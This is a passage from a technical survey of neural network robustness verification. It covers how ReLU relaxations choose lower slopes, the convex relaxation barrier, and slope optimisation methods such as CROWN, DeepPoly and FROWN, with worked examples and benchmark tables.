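There is almost no choice about the upper of the two lines that replace an unstable ReLU. A line that stays above the ReLU from l to u must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u. The top edge of the triangle has exactly these values, so no other valid upper line is lower anywhere in the range. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, also allows steeper upper lines through the point (l, 0), but these are looser everywhere else. Another upper line can help only if the range [l, u] came from a tighter method than the lines in earlier layers. The constant bound y ≤ u may then do better, for the same reason that stopping a substitution early sometimes does.

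No single lower line is best for every z, because a steeper line is closer to the ReLU for positive z and a flatter one is closer for negative z. The line that gives the tighter final bound depends on the value of z at the input where that bound reaches its extreme, and that input is unknown until the substitution is finished. The first verifiers avoided the problem by computing each slope in advance from l and u.

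### The parallel slope

The oldest of these rules comes from work on training. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, wanted to train networks to be provably robust, which requires a bound for every training image at every step. Solving an LP each time would take far too long. They derived a faster bound from the LP's dual problem, in which each unstable ReLU has a free number α between 0 and 1. This is the lower slope. They note that one could optimise it, but in practice they set

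α = u/(u − l).

This is also the slope of the upper line, so the two lines are parallel.

The main advantage is speed, because one backward pass gives both the upper and lower bounds on a neuron. When back-substitution passes an unstable ReLU with accumulated coefficient w, the new coefficient is w·u/(u − l) whether w is positive or negative. The two bounds therefore have the same coefficients at every layer and differ only in their constants.

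Wong and Kolter also offer a weaker justification. In an alternative derivation, they describe u/(u − l) as the largest slope that adds no extra term to the bound. However, their formula counts the total containing this term only when it is positive, and for a neuron that receives its lower line, the total is not positive at any slope up to 1. The argument therefore does not favour u/(u − l) over the other slopes.

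The resulting bounds were much tighter than ranges computed layer by layer. For a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, one output stayed between 1.81 and 1.85 under a small perturbation. The layer-by-layer range was [−11.68, 13.47], while Wong and Kolter's relaxation followed the true range closely. On a normally trained MNIST network, the method proved nothing at ε = 0.1. A network of the same design trained against the bound had a provable error of at most 5.82%, and a strong attack produced an error of 4.11%. This success came partly from the network adapting to the relaxation during training, which left few of its ReLUs unstable.

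Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, arrived at the same two lines without duality. They chose parallel lines for computational efficiency, and noted that their algorithm, Fast-Lin, bounds each layer in the same way as Wong and Kolter's. To test Fast-Lin, they searched for the largest ε that each method could certify and averaged the results over 100 MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target.

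On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified 0.0309 on average. An LP that kept both lower edges of every triangle certified 0.0319, and the complete solver Reluplex found the exact value, 0.0777. Keeping both edges would therefore have closed only a small part of the gap to the exact value. On a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified 0.0308 in 0.16 seconds per image, while an LP-based method certified 0.0339 in 20.8 seconds.

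A third, geometric derivation comes from DeepZ, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). DeepZ works forwards through the network, writing each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols that each range over [−1, 1]. Neurons share these symbols, which preserves some of the correlations between neurons, and DeepZ computes affine layers exactly. At an unstable ReLU, it multiplies the incoming expression by a slope λ, shifts it and adds one new symbol. In this representation, the possible outputs always fill a band between two parallel lines, so only λ remains to be chosen.

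Singh and colleagues choose the λ that gives the band the smallest area. If λ is at most u/(u − l), the upper line has to pass through (u, u), and the area is

(1 − λ)·u·(u − l),

which shrinks as λ grows. If λ is at least u/(u − l), the upper line has to pass through (l, 0), and the area is

λ·(−l)·(u − l),

which grows with λ. The minimum is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), where the area is −ul. That is exactly twice the area of the triangle.

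DeepZ replaced the slower, looser generic treatment of ReLUs in an earlier system, AI2. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it reached 97% verification accuracy at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. Neurify, a verifier that Shiqi Wang and colleagues published the same year, also used parallel lines for unstable ReLUs.

On the worked network from the earlier sections, the parallel slope does worse than the slope of 0 used so far. All three first-layer slopes become ½. The lower limit on s1 = r1 + r2 is now

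½(a + b) + ½(a − b) = a ≥ −1,

although s1 is never negative and slope 0 gave the exact limit of 0. The ReLU after s1 therefore looks unstable. The ranges of s2 and s3 also widen, to [−2.5, 3] and [−3, 2.5]. The bound on the output rises from 6.6 to 7.07, so it no longer proves that the output stays below 7. A verifier that also computes interval ranges, and keeps the tighter limit for each neuron, recovers the bound of 6.6.

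### The area rule

CROWN dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. This makes it possible to choose the lower line by the area it leaves under the upper one. The upper line is exact at both ends of the range, so the distance between the lines there is the lower line's gap, −αl at l and (1 − α)u at u. The region between them is a trapezium of width u − l, so its area is

½(u − l)(u − α(u + l)).

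This expression is linear in α, so its minimum over [0, 1] is at one of the two ends. The best slope is 1 if u is larger than −l, because the area then shrinks as α grows, and 0 if u is smaller than −l. Intermediate slopes are just as valid but never give a smaller area. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as minimising the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This gives the same slope, because the two areas differ by the area of the triangle, which does not depend on α.

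The area rule helps most when the range is far from symmetric about 0. With l = −4 and u = 1, the triangle has an area of 2 and the parallel lines enclose an area of 4. The area rule picks slope 0, which gives an area of 2.5, while slope 1 would give 10. When u = −l, however, every slope from 0 to 1 gives twice the area of the triangle, so area is no basis for choosing among them.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with Fast-Lin on the networks, test images and target classes that Weng and colleagues used. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the average largest ε that each method certified, where every pixel may change by up to ε. It also gives the average size of the smallest harmful change that an attack found.

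| Network | Fast-Lin | Area rule | Gain | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 0.022 |

The gain grows with depth, which is consistent with better lines helping at every layer, but the networks also differ in width and in the images they classify. Running time roughly doubled, from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds per image on the four-layer network and from 9.0 to 16.7 seconds on the seven-layer network. When the two slopes differ, the upper and lower bounds have different coefficients and need separate passes.

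These gains are small compared with the remaining gap between the certified bounds and the attack results. On the deepest network, the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack found was about 13 times as large as the certified perturbation. The true minimum lies somewhere between the two, and the experiment cannot show where.

Comparing results from the two papers shows how much the bounds on hidden layers matter. On the three-layer MNIST network, Weng and colleagues' LP baseline certified an average ε of 0.0243, less than the area rule's 0.0258. Given the same pre-activation bounds, an LP that keeps both lower edges can never do worse than back-substitution, which keeps only one. The LP must therefore have started from looser pre-activation bounds, and the area rule's tighter bounds in earlier layers more than offset its missing edge.

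Zhang and colleagues also extended the method to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, and tried replacing the ReLU's lower line with a parabola. The parabola can follow the ReLU's bend more closely, but the last step then becomes a quadratic program. In networks with more than two layers, the substitution has to stop at a hidden layer and use that layer's ranges.

DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, uses the same rule. For each unstable ReLU, it considers the flat and diagonal lower edges and keeps the one that leaves the smaller area. It also records a numerical range for each ReLU's output, which is [0, u] with slope 0 and [l, u] with slope 1, because the range must contain every value that the two lines allow. In the researchers' tests, DeepPoly was more precise than Fast-Lin, AI2 and DeepZ. Unlike Fast-Lin, it also handled convolutional networks.

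### Why the smallest area need not give the best bound

A function with one input is enough to show the problem. Let

f(a) = ReLU(a + 0.2) − 0.5a, with a in [−1, 1].

A ReLU network can compute the second term with a constant and a neuron that is always on, such as ReLU(a + 1). For a below −0.2, the first term is 0 and f is −0.5a. For a above −0.2, f is 0.5a + 0.2. Both pieces reach their lowest value at a = −0.2, so the true minimum is 0.1.

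The unstable ReLU has l = −0.8 and u = 1.2. Replacing it with its lower line gives

f(a) ≥ α(a + 0.2) − 0.5a = (α − 0.5)a + 0.2α,

and setting a to its worst value gives the lower bound

0.2α − |α − 0.5|.

Since u is larger than −l, the area rule picks slope 1, which gives a bound of −0.3. Slope 0 gives −0.5. The parallel slope is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and its bound of 0.02 proves that f is always positive, which the area rule fails to do. Slope 0.5 gives exactly 0.1, although the area between its lines is 1.0, compared with the minimum of 0.8.

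With slope 1, the linear bound is 0.5a + 0.2, which is lowest at a = −1. There the ReLU outputs 0 and the line gives −0.8, so the bound is 0.8 below f. With slope 0, the bound is −0.5a, which is lowest at a = 1, where the error is 1.2. Changing the slope therefore changes both the error at each input and the input where the bound is lowest. At slope 0.5, the terms containing a cancel, so the bound is the same for every a, and it touches f at a = −0.2.

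The area depends only on l and u. It contains no information about the term −0.5a, which depends on the same input. Changing the size of this term, while leaving the ReLU as it is, changes which slope is best:

| Function | True minimum | Slope 0 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.6 (parallel) | Slope 1 (area rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + 0.2) | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.48 | −0.8 |
| ReLU(a + 0.2) − 0.5a | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
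| ReLU(a + 0.2) − a | 0.2 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.28 | 0.2 |

The best slopes in the three rows are 0, 0.5 and 1. The ReLU's input has the same range in all three, so any rule based only on l and u must choose the same slope each time, and in at least two rows it will not use the best slope. Even in the first row, where there is no other term, the area rule gives a lower bound of −0.8 for a function that is never negative.

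The same conflict arises inside a single network. A hidden neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer, and each of their bounds may need a different slope for that hidden neuron. The fixed rules use one slope for all of these bounds.

The area between the two lines, divided by u − l, is their average vertical distance over the range. If many neurons contribute to a bound, and their values at the decisive input are spread over their ranges, a small average distance probably means a small total error. This plausibly explains why the area rule consistently did better than parallel lines in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A smaller area does not guarantee that any particular bound will be tighter, because the bound depends only on the error at the decisive input.

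### The jump at u = −l

The area rule also makes the slope jump between 0 and 1 as the range shifts past the point where u equals −l, even though the smallest area changes smoothly. For example, moving t from slightly below zero to slightly above it hardly changes ReLU(a + t) for a in [−1, 1]. But the rule switches from slope 0 to slope 1, and the lower bound drops from 0 to t − 1, which is almost −1.

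At the exact tie, the two original systems disagree. CROWN picks slope 1 and DeepPoly picks slope 0. This matters in the worked network because all three first-layer ranges are symmetric: [−2, 2] for a + b and a − b, and [−1, 1] for c. DeepPoly's choice gives the calculation from the first section, with an upper bound of 6.6. CROWN's choice gives the second-layer ranges

s1 in [−2, 3], s2 in [−4, 4] and s3 in [−4, 4].

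The upper lines for these ranges lead to the output bound

(3/5)(s1 + 2) + ½(s2 + 4) + ½(s3 + 4) = −(2/5)·r1 + (8/5)·r2 + 5.2.

The neuron r1 no longer cancels. It gets its lower line, a + b, and r2 gets its upper line, so the output is at most 0.4a − 1.2b + 6.8, which is at most 8.4. Two versions of the same rule give bounds of 6.6 and 8.4 for a true maximum of 6, and the parallel slope's 7.07 lies between them. Adding a tiny positive or negative constant to all three first-layer pre-activations would move either system's bound close to the other's. Here too, keeping the interval ranges wherever they are tighter reduces the bound from 8.4 to 6.6.

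In a single verification run, such a jump reduces precision somewhat but does not affect soundness. It causes more trouble in certified training, which adjusts the weights by gradient descent to improve the bound. The gradient accounts only for smooth changes in the slopes, not for the switch from 0 to 1 that a small step can cause in some of them.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Nikola Jovanović and colleagues studied why training with loose interval bounds often produces networks with higher certified robustness than training with tighter relaxations. They identified two causes, discontinuity and sensitivity. They found that the relaxation used by CROWN and DeepPoly is discontinuous. Sensitivity means that some bounds depend on the weights in a more complicated way, which makes them harder to optimise. Parallel lines vary continuously with l and u, but in their experiments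 training with them also produced less robust networks than training with intervals, so removing the discontinuity would not be enough to make a tight relaxation good for training. They also found that changes which improved tightness, continuity or sensitivity often made one of the others worse.

### What a fixed rule is good for

The strongest argument for the area rule is that choosing a slope takes only one comparison, between u and −l, with no solver or repeated passes. Each neuron's choice is independent of the others in its layer, so a computer can make them all at once. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* describes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that is as precise as the original and much faster on most networks.

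Since every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, a verifier can also try several rules and keep the tightest result. For f(a), slopes 0, 1 and 0.6 give lower bounds of −0.5, −0.3 and 0.02, and the last of these proves that f is positive. With many neurons, there are too many combinations of slopes to try them all, so later methods adjust the slopes by gradient search, often starting from the area rule's choice. If the search keeps the best bound it finds, its result is never worse than the bound from the starting slopes.

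## A limit that no choice of slopes can pass, 2019

Back-substitution cannot give a tighter bound than a certain linear program (LP), however well a verifier chooses its lower slopes, and the LP's bound is often far from the true value. Salman and colleagues proved this limit in 2019 and used more than 22 years of processor time to measure the gap between the LP's bound and the true value. They called the limit the convex relaxation barrier.

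### The problem that back-substitution approximates

Finding a network's true maximum output is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the input and every value inside the network. Affine equations and ReLU equations, y = max(0, z), connect these unknowns. A linear program (LP) can include the affine equations but not the ReLU equations, because the graph of a ReLU is not a convex set. Salman and colleagues replace each ReLU equation with two inequalities that keep y between a convex function below the ReLU and a concave function above it. The tightest such pair is the triangle relaxation, which turns the whole problem into an LP.

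Every run of the network satisfies the LP's constraints, so the LP's maximum is never below the network's true maximum. It can be higher because the constraints also allow combinations of values that no input produces.

Back-substitution simplifies the LP further by keeping only one lower line for each unstable ReLU. Salman and colleagues call this a greedy solution because it takes the worst case for each ReLU without considering the others. However, the sign rule solves the simplified problem exactly, so any precision lost relative to the LP comes from keeping only one lower line. With one line above y and one below it, the worst case is on the upper line if y's coefficient is positive and on the lower line if it is negative, whatever the other neurons do. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) identifies the procedure as Fourier–Motzkin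 elimination, a classical way of removing variables from a system of linear inequalities one at a time.

*Fastened CROWN* (2019) states as a theorem that CROWN's bound is the optimum of the LP with the same bounding lines. One condition is that the verifier uses the same lines for a given ReLU in every pass, including the passes that compute hidden-layer ranges. Otherwise the two answers can differ, probably because a ReLU's upper and lower lines can cross outside [l, u]. The LP excludes any point where the lower line is above the upper one, but back-substitution does not.

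For given pre-activation ranges, then, the only thing that separates back-substitution from the full LP is the missing lower edge of each triangle.

### Slopes as multipliers

We can prove a bound on an LP's optimum by multiplying each constraint by a non-negative number and adding the results. Any valid set of multipliers gives a bound, and finding the set that gives the best one is a second LP, called the dual. By a theorem called strong duality, this best bound equals the original LP's optimum.

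Back-substitution constructs a proof of this kind. Suppose it is computing an upper bound and reaches a ReLU output y with a negative accumulated coefficient w. The triangle provides two constraints from below, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Multiply the first by (1 − α)|w| and the second by α|w|, and add them:

|w|·y ≥ α|w|·z.

This is the lower line with slope α, so α is the share of the multiplier that goes to the diagonal edge, and the flat edge gets the rest. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) writes out this correspondence and proves that the best bound over all slopes from 0 to 1 equals the LP's optimum. No choice of slopes can do better, because each choice is one valid set of multipliers.

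The function ReLU(a + 0.2) − 0.5a from the previous section is a small example of this. Its true minimum over [−1, 1] is 0.1. Averaging y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a + 0.2 gives y ≥ 0.5a + 0.1, which is the lower bound with slope 0.5 from that section. Subtracting 0.5a leaves 0.1, the exact minimum.

The equality with the LP holds for fixed pre-activation ranges, and the best slopes can differ from one target to the next. Tighter ranges improve both methods, so no method in this framework can beat an LP whose ranges were also computed by LPs, layer by layer. A later claim that optimised slopes can beat an LP solver refers to an LP with looser ranges.

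### Why dual methods meet the same limit

Some verifiers, such as Wong and Kolter's, start from the dual problem. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published another in 2018, which attaches multipliers directly to the exact equations y = ReLU(z) instead of using the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues proved two theorems which together imply that its bounds still cannot be tighter than those from the triangle relaxation.

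The first theorem is that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum. It assumes only that the functions bounding each activation above and below have bounded steepness over the pre-activation range. For ReLU networks, this result already follows from standard LP theory, but the theorem also covers curved activations such as the sigmoid. The usual proof requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and such a point may not exist. For example, if the verifier has the range [−1, 1] for a neuron whose pre-activation value is always −1, the upper and lower limits on the ReLU's output are both 0 at that value. Salman and colleagues instead loosen all the constraints slightly and show that the optimum moves by at most a constant times the loosening, which guarantees that suitable multipliers exist.

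The second theorem says that the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same optimum as the dual of the tightest layer-wise relaxation. It assumes that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer share an input, which is always true of ReLU layers. Once the multipliers have values, the problem splits into a separate one for each neuron, which is to minimise

μz − λ·ReLU(z) over z in [l, u],

where μ and λ are the neuron's multipliers. The expression is linear in the point (z, ReLU(z)). Over the triangle, a linear expression reaches its minimum at a corner, and all three corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), lie on the ReLU's graph. Replacing the graph with the triangle therefore changes nothing.

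Together, the theorems show that the triangle LP, its dual and the dual of the exact problem all give the same bound. The result also holds for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over non-overlapping windows. It covers all the fast methods described so far, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and interval arithmetic.

### The limit on the worked network

Back-substitution bounded the output of Zelazny and colleagues' network by 6.6, but the true maximum is 6. Better lower slopes cannot reduce this bound, because every accumulated coefficient in the final pass was zero or positive, so the method used only upper lines. The ranges of s2 and s3, which determine the upper lines in the second layer, were already exact.

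The LP gives 6.6 as well. At the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, where back-substitution lost its 0.6 at the ReLU of s3, the other two ReLUs of the second layer output 2 and 3. The true output of the ReLU of s3 is 1, but its triangle allows any value up to 1.6. The values 2, 3 and 1.6 satisfy every constraint and add up to 6.6. They also satisfy the constraints given by the true range of s1, [0, 2], so the LP would still give 6.6 if every range in the network were exact.

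The triangle allows 1.6 because a convex set contains all weighted averages of its points, and (1, 1.6) is four fifths of (2, 2) plus one fifth of (−3, 0). But the network reaches s3 = 2 and s3 = −3 at different inputs, and (1, −1, 1) is a corner of the input box, so it cannot be an average of different inputs. The triangle depends only on the range of s3, so it cannot exclude the point (1, 1.6).

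### How much of the gap the best LP closes

To find out how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues compared three solvers:

- LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's method, with the parallel slope at every unstable ReLU.
- LP-LAST takes its hidden-layer ranges from LP-GREEDY but solves the final LP exactly.
- LP-ALL solves an LP for both ends of every hidden neuron's range, and then the final LP. It reaches the limit.

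LP-ALL is far too slow for ordinary use. The researchers estimated that verifying one network with 10,000 neurons on ten images would take about 100,000 LPs, or 11 days at ten seconds per LP. They solved around 100 million LPs in all on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The first experiment used MNIST digits and networks trained normally, adversarially (on examples that an attack finds during training), or for verifiability (against Wong and Kolter's bound). The table covers a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Ordinary error is the share of unmodified test images that the network misclassifies. The attack column gives a lower limit on the share of images that are not robust, and the last three columns give upper limits.

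| Training | ε | Ordinary error | Attack | MIP | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For verifiability | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
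| For verifiability | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the best possible LP (LP-ALL) lowers the upper limit from LP-GREEDY's 71.34% to 61.59%. The mixed-integer (MIP) solver lowers it to 34.37%, even though it often reached its one-hour limit per image. The MIP solver found a harmful change for 16.25% of images, so the true figure is between 16.25% and 34.37%. LP-ALL removes between 18% and 26% of the gap between LP-GREEDY's limit and the true figure. At ε = 0.03 and 0.05, it removes between about 36% and 45%.

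Salman and colleagues correctly conclude that the improvement is too small to close the gap, but it is not negligible. At ε = 0.1, the share of images proved robust rises from 28.7% to 38.4%, which is a third more images. On the normally trained network at ε = 0.02, it rises from 64.9% to 73.6%. The comparison favours the LP, however, because the baseline, LP-GREEDY, uses the parallel slope, which usually does worse than the area rule.

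One adversarially trained network has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, so its pre-activation ranges come directly from the input box and are exact. The difference between LP-GREEDY's 67.50% and LP-ALL's 60.14% at ε = 0.1 therefore comes entirely from the slopes. The MIP solver's upper limit is 30.81%, so at least 29 percentage points of LP-ALL's figure come from relaxing each ReLU separately.

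Training makes a much larger difference than the choice of slopes. At ε = 0.1, the network trained for verifiability is slightly less accurate on unmodified images than the adversarially trained one, and the attack succeeds against it slightly less often. But LP-GREEDY's limit is 18.32% for the network trained for verifiability and 71.34% for the adversarially trained one. The true figure for the former is known to be 14.45%, because the MIP solver finished on every image. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL is only 0.32 percentage points above the true figure, so the barrier has almost disappeared, but the network misclassifies 39% of unmodified images.

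Salman and colleagues therefore say that the barrier need not prevent anyone from training provably robust networks, and they cite a successful method that uses only interval bounds. Training with interval bounds is still common. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes interval arithmetic as the method of choice for bounds during training, while complete verifiers use tighter methods in their branch-and-bound searches.

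The second experiment searched for the largest ε that each solver could certify, on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives averages for some of the networks, along with the average size of the smallest harmful change that an attack found.

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 100 | Normal | 0.0142 | 0.0151 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 |
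| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500 | Normal | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 100 | For verifiability | 0.0683 | 0.0715 | 0.0740 | 0.1039 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Normal | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 |

On the adversarially trained network with nine layers, LP-ALL certifies an ε 37% larger than LP-GREEDY does, but the attack's ε is still 4.5 times as large. Solving only the final LP exactly adds just 6%, so most of the gain comes from tighter hidden-layer ranges. This agrees with the earlier finding that loose ranges do more harm in deeper networks. Small differences in the table mean little, because the searches with the two LP solvers stopped once their estimates of ε changed by less than 5% of LP-GREEDY's value.

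Because the attack may have missed smaller harmful changes, these gaps are upper limits on how loose the LPs are. The researchers found similar gaps, of two to three times, on networks with random weights, so the barrier is not a side effect of ordinary training.

### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

A given function can be written as a ReLU network in many ways, and some are easier to bound than others. The function ReLU(a + 0.2) − 0.5a, for example, equals

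0.1 + ½·ReLU(a + 0.2) + ½·ReLU(−a − 0.2).

In this form, a slope of 0 at both ReLUs gives the exact minimum of 0.1, whereas in the original form it gave −0.5. Rewriting a network might therefore avoid the barrier without a better relaxation.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions convex relaxations can express precisely. It considers continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. In the paper, a relaxation expresses a function precisely if some finite ReLU network computes the function and the relaxation gives that network's exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

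For functions of one input, back-substitution helps a great deal. Interval arithmetic can express every monotone function, but not, for example, |x|. Back-substitution can also express every convex function, even if it always uses slope 0 or always uses slope 1. The triangle relaxation expresses the same convex functions and allows exponentially more networks for each. In the sum above, each ReLU at a bend can face left or right. The triangle gives exact bounds for every combination of directions, while slope 0 does so for only one. For functions that are neither convex nor monotone, relaxing a whole layer jointly is enough, but Baader and colleagues leave open whether relaxing each ReLU separately is too.

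With two inputs, the triangle fails on a very simple function, max(x, y). No finite ReLU network that computes it has exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof has three steps:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions where it is linear. Some point on the line x = y therefore has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line.
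2. In this neighbourhood, a linear function plus a single multiple of ReLU(x − y) can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle bounds. To compute the maximum, the replacement has to be y + ReLU(x − y).
3. After shifting and rescaling the neighbourhood, consider the box [0, 1]². The difference x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the upper bound is y + ½(x − y) + ½. This reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true value is 1.

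The same argument shows that the excess is half the width of the box, however small the box is. The result rules out exact bounds but allows close approximations. Baader and other colleagues had shown in 2020 that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some finite network, possibly very large, has interval bounds correct to within that tolerance.

Only the upper bound on max(x, y) fails, because y + ReLU(x − y) is convex in its inputs. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) proves more generally that, for the convex-by-design networks it considers, the smallest output the LP allows at each fixed input is the network's actual output. The LP therefore also finds the exact minimum over a region.

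Relaxing several neurons together does not remove the limit. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study the tightest relaxation that treats each layer as a whole. They prove that for any input region and any number T, there is a ReLU network on which this relaxation is wrong by at least T. In their example, two inputs in [−1, 1] feed two ReLUs:

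u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The output is |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is never less than 1. The network can reach (u1, u2) = (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their average, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains the third, where the output would be 0, so the lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as desired.

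Relaxing several consecutive layers jointly also fails if the relaxation spans only a fixed fraction of the network's layers. A few extra layers that pass their values on unchanged can put the two halves of the example too far apart for one relaxation to cover both. Only relaxing the whole network at once is always exact. Mao and colleagues call this limit a universal convex barrier and have formalised all their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system.

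They also prove that for any network and any one input region, some equivalent network has exact bounds under the layer-by-layer joint relaxation. Their construction clips the output to its true minimum and maximum, so it needs to know the answer in advance. Mao and colleagues present this as something that relaxations of single neurons cannot do. However, it meets a weaker standard than the one Baader and colleagues set, because the network has to work on only one region. By that standard, even interval arithmetic succeeds on the maximum. The network

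1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y + ReLU(x − y)))

equals max(x, y) on [0, 1]², and its interval bounds there are exactly 0 and 1. On the smaller box [0, ½]², the triangle gives an upper bound of 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

In their case study of max(x, y), relaxing ReLU(x − y) jointly over x and y, instead of over the single number x − y, gives an upper bound of 1 on [0, 1]², which is the true maximum. The bound is also exact on every other box, because the output is linear in x, y and ReLU(x − y), and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. Grouping only the unstable ReLUs would not help here, because there is just one.

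### What lies outside the limit

The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately, over its own range and without splitting into cases. Salman and colleagues list several ways to avoid one or more of these conditions.

Branch and bound is the only one of them that can always reach the exact answer, because the LP is exact once splitting has made every ReLU stable. The universal barrier implies that a complete verifier cannot rely only on convex relaxations of a limited number of layers. Mao and colleagues recommend using relaxations as a subroutine of branch and bound.

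Other methods relax more than one quantity at a time. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relax each ReLU over all the inputs to its weighted sum, and their fast version proves more images robust than the best triangle LP. Semidefinite relaxations use quadratic constraints, which can capture interactions between neurons in the same layer, but they can be looser than the triangle LP when each layer has only one neuron. One such relaxation, *(DNN)²* (2026), reports matching the exact MIP answer in 95% of its test cases.

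A verifier can also relax a layer over a region other than a box. If the inputs form a ball in n dimensions, ordinary back-substitution constructs its lines for the surrounding box, which is much larger. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) constructs them for the ball, which can make the relaxation tighter by a factor of up to √n.

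## Choosing slopes by optimising the final bound, 2019 to 2026

The fixed rules choose each line for how closely it follows its own ReLU. Since 2019, researchers have also chosen slopes for their effect on the bound to be proved. The verifier computes the bound, works out how a small change to each slope would change it, and adjusts all the slopes to tighten it. For given pre-activation ranges, such a search can at best match the triangle LP's bound, so the convex relaxation barrier still applies. But fixed slopes often give much looser bounds than the LP, and a search can recover much of the difference without an LP solver.

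### FROWN

*Fastened CROWN* proves that back-substitution exactly solves the LP built from its own lines. To tighten a bound, a verifier must therefore either give an LP solver more than one line on each side of an activation or keep one line on each side and look for better ones. The paper introduces FROWN, which looks for better lines.

Replacing a line with one that is closer to the activation throughout its range never loosens a bound if the verifier uses the same lines for a given ReLU in every pass, as the theorem requires. FROWN drops this condition so that it can choose the lines in earlier layers separately for each neuron it bounds, but a closer line can then give a looser bound.

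The worked network shows how this can happen. The true range of s1 is [0, 2], but its linear upper bound, a + 2, reaches 3. Suppose a tighter method has found the true range. The ReLU after s1 is then stable, so back-substitution passes s1 through and bounds the output by 3. With the looser range [−2, 2], it would use the upper line ½(s1 + 2), and the bound would be ½(a + 4), which is at most 2.5. The looser line wins because the substitution evaluates it at s1 = 3, outside the range where the other line is closer. (Concretising at s1 would give 2, which beats both.)

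Even without the condition, moving a line closer to the activation at a fixed slope never loosens the bound. Each line should therefore touch the activation, and a single number can then describe it. For a ReLU, FROWN keeps the top edge of the triangle as the upper line and searches over lower slopes from 0 to 1. For the sigmoid and tanh, the number is the point where the line touches the curve. FROWN adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, then repeats the whole calculation at different perturbation sizes to find the largest ε it can certify.

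The table gives average certified ε for MNIST networks, where every pixel can change by up to ε. The LP keeps both lower edges of each triangle. Times are per image, and both methods ran on the same type of processor.

| Network | CROWN | FROWN | LP | FROWN time | LP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 11.9 s |
| 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
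| 5 layers of 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| 7 layers of 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | none | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

On the networks where the LP finished, FROWN achieved between two thirds and nine tenths of the LP's improvement over CROWN. The LP's running time rose steeply with network width, and it produced no result on the last network in the time allowed.

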